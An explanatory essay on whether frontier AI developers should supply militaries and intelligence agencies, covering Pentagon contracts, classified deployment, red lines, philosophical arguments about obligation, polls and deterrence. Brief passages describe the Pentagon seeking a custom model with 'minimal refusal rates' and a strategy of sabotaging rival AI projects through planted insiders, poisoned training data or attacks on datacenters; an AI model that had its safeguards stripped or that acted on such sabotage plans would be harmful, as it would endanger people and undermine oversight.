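# Whether frontier AI developers should build for militaries and intelligence agencies

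## What developers are asked to supply, and what they must decide

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In July 2025 the US defense department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that year) awarded contracts to all four. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that each company's contract was worth up to $200 million.

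People inside and outside frontier AI companies disagree about whether the companies should work for militaries and intelligence agencies, partly because they picture different uses. Some picture a model helping a clerk fill in a travel form, while others picture it producing a list of buildings to bomb. The same model can do both, so it helps to know what the customer uses it for, how the developer delivers it and exactly what the developer has agreed to.

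### What a model does for an army or a spy agency

Much of the work is office work. ChatGPT Mil, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that the Pentagon offers its staff, supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Translation is a similar task, though in an intelligence agency the text may come from an intercepted phone call.

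Intelligence analysts have more reports than they can read. A model summarizes them, links names across them and flags what looks new. Planners use models to draft and compare courses of action. In cyber operations, a model can look for flaws in software, either to fix one's own or to break into someone else's. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which US agencies were already using the company's model, Claude.

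Developers are also asked to supply tools for ranking targets. The Maven Smart System, built by the defense software company Palantir, pools classified data and helps commanders find and prioritise targets. McNamee, citing a Washington Post report on the US campaign in Iran in early 2026, described Maven as providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation, with Claude running inside it. The Post's report relies on unnamed sources and does not make clear how much of the ranking Claude did, as opposed to the rest of Maven.

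Software of this sort is decision support. It informs or ranks options for a human commander and does not itself release a weapon. Scientific American made the same point about Claude, which summarizes information but "can't pull a trigger". An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction matters, but less than it seems to, because a commander with little time may approve whichever option the software ranks first.

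### How the model reaches the customer

The simplest route is an unclassified service. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Its models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security grade for sensitive data that is not classified. The user count may overstate how useful the service is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes at home with a privately paid Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

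Classified work runs on separate networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, where a developer may struggle to see how its product is used, especially when a contractor stands between it and the user. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval, but the need to ask suggests that the company could not find the answer in its own records.

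OpenAI has tried to keep more ability to see how its model is used. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud deployment on which OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that screen how people use the model). Security-cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the customer. The company says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits, though no outsider can check that on a classified network.

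A customer may also want a custom model. Developers train their public models to decline some requests, and some of those refusals, such as a reluctance to discuss explosives, make no sense for military work. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first to provide custom models to national security customers. How far such tailoring may go is disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a version with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. However, the records request had excluded drafts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. In both accounts the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it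 remains unsettled whether OpenAI ever agreed.

Finally, a developer can put a model on devices in the field, such as a computer aboard a drone or vehicle ("edge deployment"). OpenAI excludes this, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would require it. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is weaker for a weapon with a steady connection to a data center, and it doesn't apply to target ranking, which can run in the cloud.

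The Pentagon also buys more than software. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of records from the July 2025 deals and found that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes and exchange information with the Pentagon.

### From bans to agreements

OpenAI's usage policy barred "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and Google's published principles ruled out AI for weapons from 2018 until February 2025. Anthropic moved into classified work first, putting Claude on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret" in late 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings until early 2026. Then Anthropic refused to drop two limits on use, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. A federal appeals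 court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon meanwhile signed up xAI and OpenAI as replacements in February. On 1 May it signed up eight firms for its classified networks, which Breaking Defense (2026) listed as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), NVIDIA, Reflection and, later the same day, Oracle. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael told Vincent. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Palantir's technology chief said the same a week later, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s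 AI*. The four developers' positions as of December 2026 are as follows.

| Developer | Unclassified service (GenAI.mil) | Classified networks | What is public about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 | Press reports of "any lawful government purpose" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since August 2026 | Agreement since February 2026; in use on Maven | "All lawful purposes", with exclusions; OpenAI has published extracts |
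| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok, since August 2026 | Agreement since February 2026; in use on Maven | The Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" |
| Anthropic | None | None; Claude removed by October 2026 | It insisted on two exclusions, which the Pentagon rejected |

The last column gives little detail because outsiders can say with some confidence who supplies the Pentagon, but with much less confidence on what terms. In a July letter to the defense secretary, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and for any differences between the eight firms' terms. The wording for Google comes from a Reuters story, carried by Hiru News, that cites another report. The records that Biddle obtained are heavily redacted and include only one contract for classified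 deployment, OpenAI's.

### Four possible answers

A developer that receives a request from the Pentagon can give at least four different answers, and public argument often runs them together.

A developer can **refuse all such work**, even help with travel forms. None of the four developers in the table has taken this position. Anthropic no longer supplies the Pentagon, but Amodei wrote that he strongly preferred to keep serving it.

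A developer can **accept some uses** and draw red lines, uses it will not allow whatever the customer wants. Anthropic drew two: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This option covers a very wide range of positions. It would include a company that helped only with maintenance records, and it included Anthropic, which supports foreign intelligence work, calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy, and offered to do research with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's models are not dependable enough to run them and that proper oversight does not yet exist.

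It can **accept all lawful purposes**, contract wording that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. The Pentagon defends the wording partly on practical grounds. According to Scientific American, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic's restrictions contained "considerable gray area" and that negotiating individual uses with a company was unworkable. The case against the wording is that the law permits a good deal. Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

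OpenAI's agreement combines these two answers. It permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds exclusions, which are not equally strong. The exclusion on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The standard in the main Pentagon directive on the subject is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each attack. OpenAI responds that the contract fixes the rules as they stood in 2026, even if the government later loosens them, and that its cloud-only delivery would keep the model out of such weapons anyway. The exclusion on surveillance, which the parties strengthened on 2 March, goes beyond the law as Amodei describes it, because it bars deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased data. It still depends on the word "intentionally" and on who judges intent.

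A developer can also **build weapons systems**. Its engineers then make something designed to find or attack targets, whereas under "all lawful purposes" they supply a general tool that the customer may use that way. The July 2025 contracts are a borderline case. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that they show company engineers helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language Biddle quotes is vaguer, referring to prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That could describe a targeting system or a better spare-parts database. With so much of the text blacked out, Goodfriend's reading is plausible but unproven.

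These questions need separate answers because the reasons for one answer do not carry over to the others. A developer can have a good argument against building weapons and still have no reason to refuse to translate captured documents. Nor is a good argument for helping with logistics enough to justify signing a contract that allows "all lawful purposes".

### The sample offer

The following offer is fictional. An invented case is easier to reason about because real contracts are secret or redacted, and loyalty to one company or another biases most discussion of them. The offer's size and length are based on OpenAI's 2025 deal, which was worth up to $200 million over two years.

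- The developer trains frontier models and has $10 billion in yearly revenue.
- The Pentagon offers it up to $200 million over two years.
- The model will run on classified networks, for "all lawful purposes".
- The Pentagon expects three uses: maintenance paperwork, summaries of intercepted messages, and ranking of strike targets.

The Pentagon would pay at most $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or only 1% of the developer's revenue. Similar companies have given up comparable sums on principle. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A board that signs only for this contract's income is probably making a mistake, but it might have better reasons, such as later contracts, goodwill in Washington or a belief that the work is right.

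The list of uses deserves more suspicion than the price, because it is only a forecast, and the clause on lawful purposes determines what is permitted. A developer might sign expecting the model to handle paperwork. Once the model is on the network, though, an officer can use it to rank targets without a new contract or a call to the company. If the model proves more useful for targeting than for paperwork, the balance among the three uses can shift within a month, and the developer may not learn of it.

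The three uses also raise different worries. Maintenance paperwork keeps aircraft flying, including aircraft that drop bombs, but it does not name anyone. A summary of intercepted messages concerns particular people, some of whom may be Americans or bystanders, and an error in it can be repeated widely before anyone checks the original messages. Which agency intercepts the messages also matters, because OpenAI's published terms exclude the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and would require a separate agreement for them. Target ranking is the use in which a model's mistakes could most directly lead to someone's death.

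The offer does not settle whether the developer may run its own classifiers, whether the Pentagon can demand a custom model that refuses less, whether a contractor will act as an intermediary, or what happens if the two sides disagree about what is lawful. The developer can negotiate each of these points, and a different answer on one of them could make a bad contract tolerable.

### The questions, in order

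Before replying, the developer has to work through twelve questions. They begin with whether there is any reason to help, then cover responsibility and terms, and end with how the work affects the company and its standing.

1. Do people with rare technical skills owe them to the defense of a democracy?
2. Would military AI from these developers make war less likely, by deterring an attack?
3. Would taking part speed up a military AI race with China?
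4. If this developer refused, would someone else do the work just as well, and would that excuse doing it? (This is the question of replaceability.)
5. How much of the blame falls on the maker of a model when an army does wrong with it? (Philosophers and lawyers call this complicity.)
6. Can the developer supply the maintenance paperwork without also helping to choose whom to kill?
7. What should it find out about a military customer before the sale, and how can it keep checking afterwards? (Companies know this as human rights due diligence.)
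8. Would it have more influence over military AI as a supplier or from outside?
9. What have scientists and engineers achieved when they refused together?
10. Would defense money gradually replace the aims for which the founders set up the company? (The usual name for this is mission drift.)
11. Can a company that has promised openness keep the promise while part of its work is classified?
12. How much trust would the contract cost it, among its own staff and the public at home, and among customers and governments abroad?

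## Do technologists owe their skills to a democracy's defense?

In April 2026 Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a list of 22 statements about technology and the nation, on X. The first is that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" and that its best engineers must help defend the country. Palantir took the statements from *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book in which its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, write that these engineers have an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". If they are right, a developer that turns down the sample offer is failing to meet an obligation.

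People who defend military work often add that elected governments, not private firms, should decide how force is used. That argument is a reason for a developer to work for the Pentagon without conditions, whereas a debt for the country's defense would be a reason to work for it at all. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

Karp and Zamiska have an interest in this argument because their company sells defense software. It took on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 following employee protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, describes the argument as aimed at that kind of resistance. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, a review in Liberties, says the book occasionally reads like "a very long recruiting brochure". That interest is a reason to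 check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The debt, premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. The industry rose on American public investment and under American protection.
2. People who benefit in this way owe something in return.
3. What they owe is defense work.

The history is mostly right. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (Dessauer, 2025) credits the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and other public bodies with helping to build the internet, GPS, search engines and self-driving cars. Karp and Zamiska add that Fairchild, an early semiconductor company, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and that for a time Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. By protection they mean the individual rights that Western countries guarantee, and they think Silicon Valley could not have risen without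 those rights. They also credit American power with a long peace among the great powers.

But this history is about an industry, while the sample offer goes to one company. A developer founded in the last decade or so inherited the internet, as did every bakery that takes orders online. If inheriting it creates a duty to do defense work, bakers have that duty too. Karp and Zamiska could correctly answer that Silicon Valley earned far more from the internet than bakers did, but companies that earn more normally pay more tax too.

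The argument is weakest where it moves from a debt to defense work. Karp and Zamiska themselves describe President Franklin Roosevelt's November 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office. Roosevelt wanted to apply the lessons of wartime science in peacetime, to public health among other things, and the challenge was to move researchers from weapons back to civilian work. A developer that used its models to find new drugs would repay the public in a way that Roosevelt had in mind. Karp and Zamiska's main complaint, that engineers spend their talent on advertising, shopping and social media, is reasonable when applied to a video-sharing app but much less so when applied to a company that works on medicine.

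### Gratitude

Philosophers have long asked whether people who benefit from a state owe it anything, a question they call the problem of political obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) defines such an obligation as a moral duty to obey the law of one's country. This definition limits how much theories of political obligation can help Karp and Zamiska, because even a successful theory would show only that engineers must obey the law, and no American law requires an engineer to take a defense job. A duty to take part in public life would be a further duty, and *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* distinguishes the two in its title.

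The theory closest to the idea of a debt is that citizens owe the state obedience out of gratitude for the benefits it gives them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets out several objections from the philosopher A. John Simmons. He argues that people owe gratitude only to someone who makes a special effort or sacrifice for them, willingly and not out of self-interest. Governments fit this description badly, since taxpayers have to fund the benefits and officials draw salaries. Military research fits it even worse, since the CIA bought equipment for spy satellites to use in its own intelligence work and received that equipment in return.

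Simmons also held that benefactors have no special right to name the repayment. Suppose a neighbor pays for a girl's schooling. She may owe him thanks, or help in his old age, but he can't wait twenty years and then demand that she, now a chemist, make explosives for him. *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998) raises this difficulty in saying exactly what people owe as an objection to gratitude theories, then turns to fairness as a better basis.

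### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic statement of that basis in 1955. When people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls took up the idea in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. Applied to defense, the argument would be that soldiers and taxpayers keep the country safe, developers enjoy that safety, and developers who refuse to help are therefore free riders. This is better than the argument from gratitude because the developer owes its share to the fellow citizens who carry the burden, whether or not the government was generous.

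Robert Nozick answered in 1974 with a story. Some neighbors set up a public address system and assign each of the 365 residents a day to play records and tell amusing stories. By the time one resident's day arrives, after 138 days, he has listened and sometimes enjoyed it. Nozick thought the resident surely had no duty to take his turn. Otherwise, anyone could obligate other people by giving them benefits they never asked for.

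Simmons distinguished between receiving a benefit and accepting it. Someone who refuses to help dig a public well and then takes water from it has accepted the benefit, and ought to contribute. National defense is different because nobody can decline it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons also observed that people commonly regard what the state gives them as something they have bought with their taxes. A developer can regard it the same way. Some founders did accept a benefit by applying for federal research grants, but a grant comes with terms, and a researcher who met them has already given what was owed in return.

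George Klosko gives the best reply. He argues that some goods are so essential that we can presume everyone wants them, and that merely receiving such a good creates a duty, as long as the good is worth the burden of providing it and that burden is shared fairly. He imagines a small territory whose neighbors have announced that they will slaughter its people. The residents introduce compulsory military service, but one man stays home because he finds it too burdensome. Most people would say that he acts wrongly, even if he has paid his taxes.

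Klosko's case supports a draft better than it supports a special duty for engineers, because the rule in his case applies to every resident. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and no rule requires AI developers to work on its defense. Palantir calls for the country to consider universal national service, which would fit the idea of fair play much better than singling out one profession. Until Congress enacts something like that, a developer's share under the rules is to pay taxes and obey the law.

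### A duty that comes from skill

Klosko's case may be persuasive because the danger is terrible and the man could help. Simmons suspected that this, rather than fairness, explained its appeal. If an engineer who landed in San Francisco last week and owes the United States nothing could stop an attack on the city, she would seem to have as strong a duty to help as a colleague who grew up there and went to college on federal money. Her duty would come from her ability to help and how badly others need it.

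A duty to protect others is a better argument for defense work than a debt is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions, Christopher Wellman's "Samaritan" duty to defend others from peril and Allen Buchanan's duty to help protect human rights when the personal burden is not too great. Both philosophers meant to explain why people should obey the law, but their reasoning extends naturally to rare skills. Paying taxes does not obviously fulfill such a duty, because money may not buy those skills in time.

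Unlike a debt, however, the duty applies only if the danger is real and the model reduces it. It also depends on whether someone else would do the job equally well. Processing maintenance paperwork in peacetime is useful, but it barely counts as rescue. The duty also isn't specific to the United States. Anyone who should protect people from aggression has a reason to help any just state under threat, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of particularity. A developer that took the duty seriously might help a threatened ally before it helped the Pentagon.

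The lack of a national tie is an advantage for a company with foreign staff. An engineer who grew up in Lagos and studied in Paris has no American upbringing to repay. If she now lives in California, she has to obey the law like everyone else there, but that is a much smaller obligation than building weapons for the American military. The company more plausibly owes a debt, since American courts protect its property and a company can certainly owe money. But it can repay a debt in work only through its staff, so it would at least have to ask for volunteers. Customers in Brazil and India also helped make the company rich, so by Karp and Zamiska's reasoning it would owe something to the defense of those countries too.

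The two developers that have explained their position most fully argue from need and ability, not from a debt that technologists owe. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. OpenAI argues that the American military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It adds that its technology will bring new risks, and that it wants the country's defenders to have the best tools. The strength of these arguments depends on the evidence that the tools make people safer.

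### Who should decide how force is used

The other argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but neither chose the head of an AI company. If that person's contract terms determine what the army may do, a private citizen has taken over a decision that belongs to the public. A developer should therefore supply the tool and leave its use to elected officials. Palantir argues that if a marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and citizens can go on debating the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, holding that AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions, according to the summary that Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) gave to voters.

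This is a strong argument against a supplier that meddles in operations. A company that switched off its model halfway through a rescue mission because it disliked the president would deserve the criticism. Amodei concedes this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

The argument is weaker against limits that a supplier states before it signs, because a supplier may decline a sale. When Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon remained free to build them or buy them elsewhere. Amodei said the department had the right to choose its contractors and offered to help it switch to another supplier. One voter told Change Research that Anthropic was like a fork company forbidding its customers to eat right-handed. That comparison fits limits added after a sale, but Amodei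 said Anthropic's contracts had never included the two disputed uses. The supplier's right to decline is a weaker defense when it has no rivals, and a refusal from Anthropic came close to a veto while Claude was alone on the classified networks.

The law also permits some things that elected officials never decided to allow. Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with AI. Each purchased record about a person may be harmless, but AI can now automatically combine such records into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. Congress did not consider and approve that capability. Even people who are content to rely on the law disagree about what it allows. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, claimed that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" for mass domestic surveillance. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*,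 the government has stretched what is "technically legal" over several decades to cover such programs. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that the remedy is a new law, and that companies should not write their own in the meantime. A new law does seem to be the remedy, but a company that declines to sell something is not making law, and Congress can still vote for the capability.

Finally, a duty to a democracy does not require carrying out every order of one administration. Christian thinkers were already separating the office from the officer in the fourth century, to explain how God could ordain political authority without approving of each tyrant. In a democracy, the legislature and the courts, like the president, have a claim on citizens' support, and a developer that sues the Pentagon or lobbies Congress is using democratic institutions. But the developer, unlike the administration,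 did not win an election, and a company that called every policy it disliked undemocratic would be appointing itself judge of the public will. A few narrow limits, announced in advance, are easier to defend than broad or shifting ones.

OpenAI defers to the government more than Anthropic does. It writes that the only good path requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and it accepts "all lawful purposes". Yet it keeps considerable control. It runs its own safety stack and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It also lists a red line that Anthropic did not insist on, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It had earlier put off classified work because it thought its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI therefore also fails Hegseth's standard of no conditions. The main difference is that OpenAI ties most of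 its contractual limits to existing law, while Anthropic acted on its own judgment that existing law was not enough.

Applied to the sample offer, these arguments count against a clause letting the developer approve or reject individual strikes, but not against removing target ranking from the permitted uses before signing, provided the Pentagon can use another supplier.

### What Americans told pollsters

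Public opinion matters to any argument that appeals to the public's right to decide. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked Americans about the debt argument in Palantir's own words, without naming Palantir. In February and March, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, other pollsters had asked about limits on military AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a survey that Morning Consult ran for a technology think tank. Advocacy groups sponsored two other polls, one published in Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) and the other reported in Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked similar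 questions. Quinnipiac telephoned a random sample, while most of the others surveyed people online.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults, ±2 points | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict, 29% full access |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
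| Rocco, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults, ±2 | Should decisions to use lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% yes |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens, ±3.4 | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use the tools any way it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters, ±2.6 | What if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military decides |
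| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, ±3.3 | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| YouGov, 20–22 April | 1,120 adult citizens, ±4 | Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt", and its engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation" to take part in national defense | 52% agree, 20% disagree, 29% not sure |

A majority thinks engineers should help defend the country, and a majority in the ITIF survey thinks companies may set limits. The two views are compatible, because a duty to take part does not determine the terms of taking part.

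The wording probably also accounts for some of the result. In April respondents saw a patriotic statement and could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure. YouGov's *We asked Americans what they think about 22 Palantir statements* warns that this format often inflates support because of "acquiescence bias", a tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. The statement did not mention AI, whereas the ITIF question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which many respondents feared. Its results are little guide to whether people would let a company refuse to process army payrolls.

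The two majorities also consist partly of different people. If the same people had answered both questions, majorities of 52% and 53% would guarantee an overlap of only 5%, though the real overlap could be much larger. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to agree with the April statement (62% versus 50%). On limits, YouGov found that Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%.

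People were less supportive of a duty that would apply to everyone. In the April poll, 37% agreed that national service should be universal and 38% disagreed. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to agree that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty (70%), and those aged 30 to 44 were the least likely (39%).

These polls can't show that a moral debt exists. But more people want companies to have limits than want the military to have a free hand, which makes it harder to argue that companies must drop their limits out of respect for the public. These opinions are tentative, since 56% of the people in the ITIF survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Support for limits also doesn't imply trust in the companies. In the same survey, only 14% trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as for the military, while 22% chose an independent review board. Quinnipiac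 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% wanted independent safety standards.

None of the polls covers maintenance paperwork, and they cover the other two uses in the sample offer only approximately. The closest match to summarizing intercepted messages is military surveillance "for security purposes", on which the March Quinnipiac University Poll found a nearly even split, 45% to 44%. Most respondents opposed using AI to select targets. A question about ranking targets might have drawn less opposition, because "select" suggests a larger role for AI. Still, a developer that agrees to rank targets can't assume that the public supports it just because 52% think its engineers should help to defend the country.

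## Would military AI from these developers deter war?

To deter an attack is to persuade a rival that it would do better to hold back. If frontier models help a democracy do that, a developer that supplies them may save more lives than its models help to take. That would be a better reason to accept the sample offer than any debt to the Pentagon for the early internet. The argument depends on four claims:

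1. Frontier models give the forces that use them a real military advantage.
2. Rival governments can see the advantage.
3. They believe that its owner would use it.
4. They therefore hold back.

A board that gave each of the four claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the whole argument only about a 41% chance. Those odds could still justify a good deal of work, since a war between the United States and China could kill millions of people.

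### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its attack would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even a successful attack would do it more harm than good. Laying mines off a beach is an example of denial, and threatening to bomb the invader's oil refineries is an example of punishment.

Suppose a rival has a chance *p* of winning, would gain *G* by winning, expects to suffer a cost *C* either way, and values holding back at *W*. It attacks if

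*pG* − *C* > *W*

Denial lowers *p* and punishment raises *C*. The formula leaves out pride, error and domestic politics, but it shows that *W* matters too. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory, held that a threat deters a rival only if the rival also believes that complying will keep it safe. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to wait.

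Most military uses of AI can serve either kind of deterrence.

| Use of a model | Denial | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | More aircraft and ships are ready when an attack comes | The same aircraft can retaliate |
| Summaries of intercepted messages | Earlier warning makes a surprise attack harder | Analysts can identify who was behind an attack |
| Target ranking | Commanders can hit an invading force faster | Commanders can hit what the rival's leaders value |
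| Finding software flaws | Engineers repair their own networks | Hackers break into the rival's power grid |
| Drones with some autonomy | Large numbers can stop a landing | Large numbers can raid distant cities |

A developer can't limit its work to deterrence by denial just by choosing the task, because a system that ranks landing craft as targets can also rank power stations. But threats of denial are easier to believe than threats of punishment. A rival will expect a country to defend its own beaches, but may doubt that it would bomb the rival's refineries if the rival could retaliate in kind.

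### Three versions of the argument

Karp and Zamiska rely mostly on the threat of punishment. In a book extract published by Semafor, they quote Schelling's remark that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" and argue that durable peace often requires a credible threat of war. They think software will supply that threat if the state and the technology industry work together closely enough to keep a lasting advantage. They attach few other conditions, and they do not discuss in the extract how to reassure a rival.

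Palantir's summary of the book adds that AI will soon replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. This is doubtful. The long peace that Karp and Zamiska celebrate occurred under nuclear weapons, so it is evidence for nuclear deterrence at most. After Hiroshima, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do, but AI that produces a better list of targets is a much less vivid threat.

Amodei's version is about the balance of power. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined them. *The Adolescence of Technology* explains why he thinks they need that lead. He expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems that each match the best human experts. A state without one could not build enough drones or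 defend its networks against a state that had one. Each generation of AI also helps build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. He wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily before China can do the same to them.

He attaches several conditions. Democracies should not sell China advanced chips or the tools to make them, and they should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. They should take extreme care with fully autonomous weapons and with AI that advises on strategy, perhaps by having branches of government other than the executive oversee them. He mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

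Some of what Amodei recommends goes beyond deterrence. He wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". There may be good reasons for that, but an autocratic government that reads this will not conclude that holding back would keep it safe. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. A critic in *Current Affairs* objects to the strategy's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

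In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) aim to deter attempts to monopolize advanced AI, rather than war. They argue that a state that built AI far beyond its rivals' would threaten them whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. They could use planted or extorted insiders to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the datacenter. Knowing this, no state would attempt such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

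For the standoff to stay peaceful, Hendrycks and his coauthors want each side to know which acts would provoke which responses. They also want governments to keep chips from rogue actors, put large datacenters far from cities, and let inspectors tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence itself risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Developers need better security for other reasons, but it could remove the milder options of hacking and sabotage.

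Amodei disagrees with Hendrycks and his coauthors about whether China would let a coalition outclass it. Amodei relies on China being several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and expects the critical period to come before it catches up. Hendrycks and his coauthors think superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But it decided not to, so the example supports either side.

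### Can rivals see the advantage and believe in it?

How much of an advantage a rival would see depends on more than the model. Hendrycks and his coauthors note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used them more systematically in the Second. Even if a superintelligence designed a missile defense system, factories would still need time to build it. A model that ranks a thousand targets an hour adds little for an army with fifty missiles. The case for an advantage is stronger with drones, which Amodei says have been key to Ukraine's defense.

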